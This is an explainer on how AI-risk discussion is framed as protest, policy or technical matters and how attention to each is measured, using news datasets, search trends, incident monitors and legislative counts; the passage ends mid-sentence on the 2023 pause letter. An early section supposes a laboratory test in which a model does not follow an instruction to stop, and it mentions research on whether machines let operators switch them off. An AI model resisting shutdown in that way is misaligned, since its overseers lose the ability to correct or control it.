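# How public discussion of AI risk moves between protest, policy and technical framings

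## What are the protest, policy and technical framings of AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm through misuse, accidents, lost jobs, biased decisions, or people losing control of the systems they build. The most serious form is existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Specialists argued about these dangers for years before most people had heard of them. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the argument has taken place in public, and people who share the worry present it in different ways. Campaigners may call for protest, ministers for laws, and engineers for better safety research, though many people have argued for all three.

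Communication scholars study such differences as framing, which means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular cause, judgement or remedy stands out. The standard account comes from Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, who wrote in 1993 that someone who frames an issue defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War, in which journalists presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts, and one sentence can contain several. Framing also leaves things out, so readers of the Cold War coverage learned little about land, wages or local grievances.

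Sociologists use the word a little more broadly, to mean the schemas people use to interpret the world and act in it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for such schemas in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that people used frames when they had to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, keep up with the news, explain AI to colleagues or family, or trade one goal against another. One of the three big debates they describe is whether to slow down or speed up AI development. That debate cuts across the protest, policy and technical framings, because a person can want a slowdown through street pressure, legislation or stricter engineering.

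The protest framing presents AI risk as a wrong that the public must stop through demonstrations, boycotts, strikes or demands on companies. The policy framing treats it as a matter for laws, regulators, treaties, standards or summits, and the technical framing treats it as a matter for research, testing and engineering. The three framings differ mainly in the remedy, one of Entman's four parts of a frame, and can describe the problem in exactly the same words.

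### One claim, three framings

One claim about AI risk is that developers cannot reliably control their most capable systems. For example, a laboratory might publish a test in which its newest model did not follow an instruction to stop.

A protester would probably start with the people who run the laboratory, who knew about the result and kept building because a rival would otherwise get ahead or because investors expected a product. In this framing, a few executives are committing a serious wrong by imposing a danger on everybody else, who never agreed to it. Since the executives have shown that they won't stop by themselves, the public has to make them halt.

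A legislator would say the same executives are behaving much as one would expect. No law required them to run the test, publish it or act on it, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to one that didn't. On this view, the cause is a gap in the rules, so much of the blame moves to the state. Parliaments and regulators must act, and if the competition crosses borders, governments must negotiate with each other. Remedies include licences, compulsory testing, legal liability and treaties.

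In the technical framing, AI risk comes from a gap in knowledge. Current training methods do not reliably make systems obedient, and no test is good enough to catch every failure before release. Often nobody is to blame, or someone is only mildly at fault for releasing a system too early or evaluating it too little. Researchers are expected to respond with better training methods, monitoring and containment.

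Small choices of grammar shift a listener's attention between an AI system and the company that built it. "The model disobeyed" leaves out the company, while "the company built a model it could not control" includes it. Anthis and colleagues cite a similar argument by Johnson and Verdicchio, who want people to think of an AI system as the software together with the humans around it. Johnson and Verdicchio also warn that debates on AI risk can mistake a machine's autonomy for the autonomy of the people driving the harm.

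The technical framing also settles who gets a say, though it sounds the most neutral of the three. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner observe that experts in every field, including bankers, doctors and soldiers, spend much of their time persuading others that outsiders are not qualified to decide. They usually argue that the questions are highly technical or that the social effects are slight, neutral or unavoidable. When this works, the result is what Jones and Baumgartner call a policy monopoly, an institutional structure that limits access to decisions, together with a powerful idea that makes the arrangement look right. Controlling a capable AI system may still be a hard research problem that public or political will alone can't solve. But whether anyone should build the system is not a question for specialists alone, and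 a speaker who starts by asking how to make it safe may never raise it.

### Where the categories overlap

The word "pause" shows that vocabulary is a poor guide to framing. An AI pause is a temporary halt to training more capable AI systems. Protesters can print the word on a placard, and diplomats can write it into a draft treaty, with clauses on inspection and on when training may resume. A company can also pause a training run because a safety test failed, and restart it once its engineers have fixed the fault, without conceding anything to outsiders. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts how the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories in March 2023 to pause for at least six months. That was a public demand on companies about an engineering matter. To count protest in the news, a researcher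 therefore has to read each sentence that contains "pause" and see who is supposed to do what, and under whose pressure.

Tactics and remedies can also belong to different framings. People who march on a parliament to demand a licensing law are using both the protest and policy framings, because they are using public pressure to seek legislation. A law that requires companies to test their models depends on technical work to develop a useful test. It makes sense to let one text have two framings in such cases.

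The framing also doesn't depend on the kind of harm people fear. Illustrators who strike over lost commissions are using the protest framing to talk about jobs. A mathematical paper on whether a machine would let its operators switch it off belongs to the technical framing, though its motive may be to prevent human extinction. The policy framing covers both a bill on biased hiring software and a treaty against uncontrollable AI.

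People treat harm and framing as the same thing partly because of a popular stereotype of two hostile camps, which Bristow and colleagues dispute. In the stereotype, an "Ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and thinks these problems have social roots. An "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and thinks the problem is technical. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) If this were accurate, knowing which harm people care about would be enough to know how they frame it. Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps overlap and disagree internally, that both accept the need for strong regulation, and that they support many of the same policy proposals. They think some differences are real, especially over how likely an uncontrollable AI is. They also object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction, since a biased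 policing tool is a safety matter for the people it is used against.

Many studies of AI news classify coverage by harm or attitude. Gilardi and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster. A rise in the existential risk narrative would show more talk of catastrophe, but not whether that talk was about marches, laws or experiments.

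### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Attention is how much coverage, searching, discussion or official time an issue receives. It differs from agreement, because a person can read about AI every day and still think the danger is overblown. Attention often jumps after a shock, a sudden, datable event that may change the attention an issue gets or how people frame it. Two political science theories describe what happens next.

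The older one is by Anthony Downs, an American economist. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was trying to explain why Americans had so quickly become alarmed about the environment, when the environment itself had changed much more slowly. His answer was that public perception of most domestic crises follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, and tracks real conditions only loosely. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order:

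1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public finally notices.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. Downs's example was the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. The euphoria is the odd part: people become frightened and at the same time confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon, without any fundamental reordering.
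3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, and part of the trouble turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog, and the people breathing it want to keep their cars.
4. Intense public interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others push a threatening thought away, others are bored, and by then some newer issue is usually in its own stage of alarm.
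5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Downs claimed only that some problems go through this cycle, and that those tend to have three characteristics: a minority suffers from the problem far more than the majority does; the arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. AI risk fits some of these better than others. The second fits well, because many people use the AI products that worry them. The first fits job losses in particular trades but hardly fits extinction, which would affect everyone and has not yet harmed anyone. The third is also a poor fit, because it's difficult to call the subject dull while new systems keep arriving.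 On Downs's own terms, attention to AI risk might fade more slowly than attention to poor public transport (one of his examples), or fade and come back repeatedly.

Downs worked from his impressions and did not count anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation, to see whether the events in each policy area clustered in time. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. They also reported that activity declined after the peak but did not return to its old low level. In the areas they compared, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before.

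That average deserves some caution because their "1930s" cover less than seven years of data and their "1970s" cover twelve and a half. Measured per year, government activity on defence, international affairs and welfare was higher after the peak than before it, but activity on transportation and housing was lower. They list education as a supporting case, but their own table puts its peak in the 1970s, which leaves no later period to measure. In these data, lasting government activity after a burst of concern looks common but far from universal.

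### Baumgartner, Jones and what a burst leaves behind

Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the cost of a solution before or after the government responds. The order matters because enthusiasm may fade before the government has set up any programmes or agencies, but those that already exist do not disappear when people lose interest.

That possibility is central to the rival theory, punctuated equilibrium, which Jones and Baumgartner developed from long histories of issues such as nuclear power, smoking and car safety. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain the mechanism through the limits of attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time, so communities of specialists handle the thousands of others, making small adjustments with little public attention.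 Occasionally, somebody persuades others to see an issue differently, newcomers decide that it concerns them too, and several institutions claim the right to decide it. Small events can then have large effects, because each new participant attracts more. Major policy changes tend to happen in this phase. Afterwards the issue returns to the specialists, but the new laws and agencies remain and often hold policy at a new level long after public attention has faded.

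Framing, which this account calls "policy image", is central to its explanation. A small circle controlled civilian nuclear power while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. That monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. Crime policy went through a burst of change in the late 1960s, when press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968. The three measures stopped moving together after that year, but federal spending on crime and justice still doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the primary cause. They add that reaching the agenda does not guarantee major change, because opponents often weaken a reform when the decisions are made.

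The two theories are more alike than textbook contrasts suggest. Downs wrote that institutions founded during the alarm "almost always persist" and usually have some effect. But he treated them as a residue, whereas for Baumgartner and Jones they can be the main result. The two theories predict the following after a shock.

| What to look at | Issue-attention cycle | Punctuated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
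| Attention | A jump, then a decline while the problem is still largely unsolved, with occasional revivals | A jump and a decline as well, so the decline alone settles little |
| Framing | Early confidence in a solution gives way to talk of what it would cost | A new image of the issue brings in people and institutions that had stayed away |
| Institutions | Some new bodies survive, with modest effect | Either new bodies and rules hold policy at a new level, or opponents blunt the reform and little changes |
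| What would count against it | Attention stays near its peak for years, or falls only as the problem eases | Major policy change comes without any earlier rise in attention, or new institutions disappear along with the headlines |

A decline in news stories therefore fits both theories, and choosing between them requires tracking laws, budgets and agencies as well. Peters and Hogwood needed almost fifty years of records. A few months after a shock, researchers can see whether attention has dropped, but it is much too early to know whether a new agency will outlast the interest that led to its creation.

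## How is attention to each framing measured?

Researchers usually track attention over time by counting news articles or Google searches, because both come with dates, exist in huge quantities, and cost little or nothing to use. Neither source is sorted into protest, policy and technical framings, so researchers have to add those categories themselves, and the results depend a good deal on how they do it.

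### A million news articles

Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026) built a dataset of 1,116,091 online news articles about the governance of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The articles date from November 2022 to June 2026. They come from GDELT, a project that monitors online news across the world and publishes a machine-readable record of each article, with its web address, its themes, the names in it and the speech it quotes. The three researchers processed these records in four steps:

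1. They selected articles that met two conditions. An article had to match a list of 34 generative AI terms, and it had to show some sign that it concerned governance: a policy keyword, one of GDELT's own theme codes, or a telltale pattern in the web address.
2. A program searched each record for words belonging to six frames: innovation and opportunity, risk and safety, regulation and governance, rights and privacy, economic competition and labour, and misinformation and integrity. The word lists cover nine languages and contain 959 terms, of which 318 are English.
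3. The program then checked the match with a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each frame has a positive and a negative pole, and the program scored each article between −1 and +1 according to which pole it was closer to.
4. An article counted as having a frame only if a keyword matched and the embedding score was above zero. It could have several frames at once.

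The third step is needed because matching keywords alone leads to mistakes. A story about a restaurant chain's new chatbot might mention food safety, and a word list can't be used to distinguish that from the safety of the chatbot. But requiring both tests is strict, and only 455,349 articles (40.8 per cent) have a confirmed frame.

The researchers assigned frames using the names and quotations that GDELT had extracted, and the dataset doesn't include the text of the articles. This omission could greatly affect which frame an article gets. If a reporter explains a danger at length in her own words but quotes only a company spokesman, the record may look like a business story. The word lists may also work better in English, since those for the other eight languages average about 80 terms each.

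The filter in the first step creates a more predictable problem, because it uses some of the same vocabulary as the regulation frame and so favours articles about regulation. Suppose journalists publish 1,000 articles about AI, of which 100 discuss regulation, another 100 discuss danger, and 800 discuss neither. A filter for policy words keeps all 100 regulation articles, but only those danger articles that happen to contain a policy word, such as the name of a ministry. If it keeps 30 danger articles and 170 of the 800 others, regulation appears in 33 per cent of the 300 filtered articles and danger in 10 per cent, though the two were equally common before filtering.

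In the real dataset, 16.6 per cent of articles have the regulation frame, but the researchers warn that the overlap probably inflates this figure. The dataset therefore doesn't show that journalists care more about regulation than about risk. Monthly changes in the regulation frame's share are more reliable, provided the filter inflates the share by about the same amount each month.

For anyone interested in protest, the bigger limitation is that none of the six frames covers it. The regulation frame corresponds fairly well to the policy framing. The risk frame covers harms, threats, safety risks and existential concerns, so it could include stories about both a march outside a laboratory and a new method for testing models. Some of these stories may be missing from the dataset, because a report on a sit-in or an experiment that doesn't discuss policy would probably fail the governance condition.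 The dataset can show whether journalists moved between the risk and regulation frames, which is only part of the question.

Adding a protest frame would mean going back to GDELT, dropping the governance condition and writing a new word list. That list would be awkward to write because "strike" is also a military word, "march" is also a month, and "pause" can belong to any of the three framings.

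Other news datasets show how much the total depends on the search. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* also draws on GDELT, but covers 141,509 articles, in more than 100 languages, from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Education is one of its main themes. The dataset of 1.1 million articles has no education frame, so the same stories would fall under another heading or none. Findings about what coverage "focused on" therefore depend partly on which categories were available.

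### Before and after an event

An event study compares a measure in matched periods before and after a dated event. Couaran, Pathania and Nair did this for 11 milestones in AI governance, using a simple rule:

- window = the smallest of (days since the previous milestone, days until the next milestone, 90)
- effect = a frame's mean share of articles after the milestone − its mean share before

The rule keeps a window from stretching past a neighbouring milestone, so milestones close together get very short windows. Three of the 11 milestones have fewer than 21 days on each side, and the researchers treat those as only indicative.

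Here is how it works with invented numbers. Governments sign a declaration on AI on 10 April. The previous milestone was on 1 March, 40 days earlier, and the next is on 25 May, 45 days later. The smallest of 40, 45 and 90 is 40, so the comparison uses the 40 days before the declaration and the 40 days after it. Before, 120 out of 1,000 articles have the risk frame, which is 12 per cent. Afterwards 210 out of 1,500 do, which is 14 per cent. The effect is therefore +2 percentage points. (The number of risk articles rose by 75 per cent, so somebody who counted articles would describe the same event much more dramatically.)

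The declaration may not have caused those two points. If the share rose steadily from 11 to 13 per cent in the first 40 days, and kept rising at the same rate to 15 per cent in the next 40, its averages for the two periods would be 12 and 14 per cent. The event study would then show an effect of +2 points even though the declaration had changed nothing.

One milestone can also distort the measured effect of another, even though their windows stop at the neighbouring dates. The days between 1 March and 10 April can serve as "after" for the first milestone and "before" for the second. If the March event set off a burst of risk coverage that was still fading in April, the baseline for the declaration would be too high and its effect would look too small. Other events in the same weeks, such as the release of a popular new model, may also have affected coverage.

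A partial remedy is a placebo test, which repeats the comparison on dates when nothing notable happened. If those dates show effects just as large, there is little reason to attribute the original effect to the milestone.

### What Google Trends measures

Searches are closer to what the public wanted to know than news, which shows what editors chose to publish. Google's free service, Google Trends, provides a relative score for searches, not the number of them. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. It then sets the highest point in the graph to 100 and shows every other point as a percentage of that peak.

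The next table uses invented numbers, with the total number of Google searches held constant. In it, term A is 100 times as popular as term B.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for term A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Score for A, downloaded alone | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Searches for term B | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Score for B, downloaded alone | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Score for B, downloaded together with A | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |

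Someone who downloads "AI protest", "AI regulation" and "AI safety" one at a time will get three lines that each reach 100. They can learn when interest in each term peaked, but not which term interested the most people. A higher peak later on also lowers all the earlier scores. If a term peaked at 4,000 searches in March and then reached 8,000 in April, its score for March would fall from 100 to 50.

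The scores are easier to interpret when a familiar topic is plotted on the same graph, as Stewart did in *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023), published by the research group AI Impacts. In the months after its launch, Americans searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Worldwide searches about AI roughly tripled in less than a year, from about as common as searches about dinosaurs to about as common as searches about birds. Searches about AI alignment roughly quadrupled in two years, but were still only about as common as searches about colonising the moon. Stewart did no statistical analysis and couldn't tell by eye whether ChatGPT's launch had affected interest in alignment. A shock can evidently make many more people curious about AI than about its risks.

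Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, used a statistical way round the scaling problem. They downloaded monthly US scores for 20 search terms from January 2014 to December 2023, each term separately, and combined them into one index:

index in month *m* = sum over all terms of *weight* × (*score in month m* − *average score*) / *standard deviation of the score*

Subtracting a term's average score and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how much the score usually varies) removes the effect of Google's arbitrary scale, since doubling every score for the term would not change the result. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of terms that accounts for the most variation in their scores. Here, a single combination accounted for 58.8 per cent of that variation.

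This allows the terms to be combined but discards their search volumes, so a term that hardly anybody searches for can move the index as much as one that millions do. The list includes "machine learning", "robotics", "deepfake" and "AI regulation", but it has no terms about protest and omits both "AI safety" and "AI risk". A second combination of the terms, which accounts for 13.1 per cent of the variation, separates the later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier patterns. It is probably closer to public worry about AI, but it isn't part of the index. As a check, Rafe and Das compared their index with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but three surveys are too few to show much.

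Rafe and Das then ran a placebo test on four milestones of 2022: the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October) and the release of ChatGPT (November). For every month of that year, they compared one model fitted to the 12 months before and the 12 months after with two models, each fitted to one of those halves. If an event had changed the pattern, the two models should do better. The eight months without a milestone were the placebos. February 2022, one of these placebos, had the highest score, and ChatGPT's month came 11th out of 12. Rafe and Das conclude that there was no robust break at any of the milestones.

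Their ranking has some slips. They write that no milestone is in the top three, but their table has DALL-E 2 in second place. The table also puts the month of the AI Bill of Rights tenth, although that month has the fifth-highest score. In the correct order, the four milestones rank second, fifth, ninth and 11th. Their average position is 6.75, close to the 6.5 expected for four dates picked at random, so the conclusion still holds.

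Rafe and Das were not testing whether searches jumped when ChatGPT came out, though, so their result is very little evidence for or against a burst of curiosity. Their score adds together how well a model predicts searches and how well it predicts the publication of AI patents. February scored highest entirely because of the patents; on searches, the two separate models did worse than the single one. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the first full month in which people could search for it was December, which is one of the placebos. The result does not support the idea that each 2022 milestone began a new era in how searches and patents moved together.

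Search scores sometimes move for no visible reason. On 5 June 2025, Google's scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. They stayed high for eight weeks, then dropped back on 2 August to their earlier path of steady growth. The dates fit poorly with one suggested explanation, a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the rise, and a six-week consultation would have closed about two weeks before the drop. Public interest also usually fades gradually, as in the later stages of Downs's cycle. A plateau that starts and ends suddenly looks more like automated searching or a change in Google's data processing, though this is a guess.

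An event study of something that happened in early June 2025 would have found a large, clear effect that was probably false. A researcher who sees such a jump should check whether searches for unrelated terms also jumped that day and whether news coverage of AI risk changed.

### More incidents, or just more AI news?

Another approach is to count the harmful events that journalists report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that does this automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Two OpenAI language models, first a small one and then a larger one, sort the AI-related events into incidents, which have caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly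 lead to harm; and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of the article labels differ from the event's label, the event's label is changed.

Counts of AI incidents have risen. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which draws on Stanford's yearly AI Index, gives the OECD's monthly count as 435 at the start of 2026, after an average above 300 over the preceding months. The separate AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

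These figures are volumes, and AI news as a whole was growing too. If reported incidents triple while AI news quadruples, incidents' share of AI news falls by a quarter. On the page for its monitor, *AIM*, the OECD says that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a summary of a conference talk in January, says that the number of incidents relative to all detected AI events "remains stable". The two statements may refer to different periods, or to slightly different totals. Either way, the rising count of incidents doesn't show that harm takes up a growing share of AI coverage, because most of the increase could reflect how much more journalists write about AI.

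The total can stay flat even when coverage shifts a lot between topics. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some shrank, and others came and went. Similarly, TIME reported that in 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose. However, these categories are types of harm rather than framings.

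The monitor has quirks that matter for anyone who uses it to measure attention:

- An event counts once, however many articles it gets. A break-in that fills front pages for days weighs the same as a scam in one local newspaper.
- The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A long-running story may therefore count several times.
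- The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying the older entries since then. Until it finishes, part of any rise across that date could come from the change.
- The methodology page says that the software finds around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and further down it says 30. The first number fits the monthly totals above 300, and the second would give about 900.

The definition of a hazard is also broad. The OECD monitor includes policy stories such as Norway's restrictions on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against an American ban on Chinese components. It classes Australia's announcement of an AI regulator as an incident, because the government was responding to an AI agent's breach of a health department website. A rise in the incident count can therefore come partly from governments reacting to earlier incidents.

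The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that entries are added after the events they describe, with a delay that varies considerably. Measuring whether incidents rose after a particular week therefore requires the event dates, and the data for the most recent months are incomplete.

### Protests, parliaments and papers

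Counting words in the news measures protest indirectly, but some projects count protests themselves. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) records political violence and demonstrations around the world, and the Crowd Counting Consortium records political gatherings in the United States. ACLED's main categories describe how a protest went, such as whether it was peaceful or the authorities used force, so a researcher looking for AI protests has to search the written notes on each event. The Consortium records what the protesters demanded, which makes the search easier.

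Protest counts depend on what is classed as an AI protest. Residents who march against a data centre because of its noise and water use are protesting against the AI industry, but they may not be thinking about AI risk. Boycotts and open letters use the protest framing but involve no gathering to count. The counts also rely partly on news and social media reports. When AI is a big story, an editor is more likely to send someone to cover 20 people outside an office, so the count can rise even if the number of protests does not. Organisers, police and reporters also often disagree about crowd size.

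The best-known count for the policy framing is in *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of an earlier AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It reports 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3 per cent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the number in 2016. These totals are enough to show a long-term rise, but an average of 25 mentions per country a year is far too few to show what any one parliament did in the weeks after a shock.

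A count of mentions also doesn't show whether speakers want to promote AI or restrict it. A minister who promises money for data centres and a backbencher who demands a moratorium each add to the count. Counts of laws have the same weakness, because they would look much the same whether legislators were tightening the rules on AI or loosening them. The number of AI-related laws that American states passed grew from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that state legislatures have since passed a record number of AI-related bills, while federal policy moved toward deregulation.

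*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) tries to measure the content of 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. It uses two measures. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a given risk, and depth is the share of those documents that treat the risk substantively. In an invented example, if 200 documents mention cyberattacks and 20 of them go into any detail, breadth is 29 per cent and depth is 10 per cent. This separates topics that lawmakers work on from those they merely list in a preamble. But the collection mixes enacted measures with proposals, so the results mainly measure "documentary attention", in the paper's words. A bill that died in committee, for example, is evidence that someone in Congress cared about a risk, but not that the government acted on it.

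The obvious way to measure attention to the technical framing is to count papers on AI safety, but the result depends on how broadly one defines the field. Stanford HAI, for example, uses the category "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. A count based on that category could double because of work on biased hiring software, even if there were no more papers on whether people can keep control of AI systems. A narrower count might leave out the bias papers, which would revive the old dispute over what counts as "safety". The total number of AI papers is also growing, so it is more useful to measure safety papers as a share of that total. Even a perfect count would measure only the activity of specialists. A few television interviews could lead the public to see AI risk as an engineering problem without any change in the number of papers.

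Work on a safety paper that comes out two weeks after a shock almost certainly began before the shock. Rafe and Das faced a similar choice of dates with patents, and used publication instead of filing because they wanted the moment when the public could see an invention. For a study of how researchers react to a shock, the date when the work started would be better, but that date is hard to find.

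To track how attention moves between framings, researchers need to plot protests, legislation and research on the same timeline. Baumgartner and colleagues did something similar for American crime policy, comparing press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings. Counts of AI protests, legislative mentions and papers have no common unit, so each has to be compared with its own past level. A study might find, for example, that protests ran at twice their usual level while legislative mentions stayed flat.

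The three groups also work at different speeds. Protesters can be on the street within days, while a parliament may be in recess and take weeks to hold a debate, and a research team may need most of a year to publish. Even if all three reacted on the same morning, the data would show protest first, then policy, then research, and readers could easily mistake this sequence for public attention moving from one framing to the next. Dating each group's reaction by the earliest trace it leaves, such as a protest permit, a parliamentary question or a first call for research proposals, partly corrects for this.

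## How did news framing change from ChatGPT's launch to mid-2026?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, news sites that had largely ignored AI began to write about it constantly. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) measured the change on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from the six months on either side of the launch. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch. They chose the sites from a traffic ranking to study the news that the broader public reads. They excluded sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times, because collecting paywalled articles is technically difficult and raises legal and ethical problems.

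Their paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but in the results the average number of articles a month rose only 6.4-fold, from 132 to 842. No other overall figure in the paper reaches ten. Articles after the launch also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), but even the total number of mentions grew only about 8.5-fold. Coverage did grow roughly tenfold on the five Indian sites. For the whole collection, sixfold is the better figure. It may be slightly high because the researchers found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages, and one of their three search terms was "ChatGPT", which could hardly turn up anything from before the launch.

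Ryazanov and colleagues used "frame" in a narrower, linguistic sense. A program labelled the kinds of situation that the words in each sentence evoke. For example, a sentence in which teachers warn about chatbots would be labelled as a warning, with a speaker and a topic. The researchers picked out 19 kinds of situation connected with danger, such as warnings, attacks and thefts. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Part of that rise could come from articles mentioning AI more often, which gives them more chances to include a danger word. But danger-related labels also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, which article length can't explain. The share of labels that were warnings tripled.

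Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and noted whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. One judged AI to be the source in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones; the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences that described a threat without specifying what AI might do also roughly doubled.

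Fear of superhuman machines doesn't seem to have driven the change. About 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can) both before and after the launch. This share is only a rough guide to talk of existential risk, since a journalist can write about extinction without using the term. Readers came across the term more often mainly because there was much more AI news. The number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the next six.

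Not all of this can be credited to ChatGPT, because the second period runs to 31 May 2023. It also includes the release of OpenAI's more capable model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google to speak about the dangers of AI. All three probably led to sentences containing the word "warn". Ryazanov and colleagues say they don't establish causes. Splitting their second period at the end of March would show how much of the increase in warnings came before the letter.

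*When Politicians Talk AI*, a study of parliamentary debates, found that after ChatGPT's release, discussion of AI also rose steeply in every legislature it examined, mostly about ethics and regulation. American legislators stressed defence, those in Singapore stressed innovation and the workforce, and those in the EU stressed ethical governance.

News coverage nevertheless remained more often positive than negative as it grew. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's study of nearly 300,000 articles, counted fewer than 1,000 mainstream articles a month on generative AI throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. Positive articles were the largest group throughout the period to July 2025, and fewer than 30 per cent were negative. This is consistent with the finding about danger, because a positive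 article about a start-up can also mention fraud.

### Who wrote about long-term risk in Sweden?

Opinion pages show who wants to make an argument about AI. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the pieces between them and classified each by its core argument. The categories included short-term risk, meaning a concrete problem that exists now, and long-term risk, meaning a hypothetical or existential one.

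| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

(Some of these rows don't match the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give elsewhere. They count 14 pieces by politicians, for example, but classify only 12.)

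The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the increase in risk arguments concerned short-term risks, though arguments about long-term risks also rose. No politicians or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. The academics who did were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one person wrote all four of the mathematicians' pieces. Only 11 pieces covered long-term risk, so a single author could noticeably change the picture of the national debate.

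Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the Swedish discussion, which is unusual in a country where parties have traditionally shaped opinion. They suggest that the important political decisions were being made at EU level. Their categories describe the kind of harm, so the study can't show whether the academics wanted laws, research or protests.

### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The letter combined the protest, technical and policy framings. It publicly asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, proposed that they use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve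 Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed the letter.

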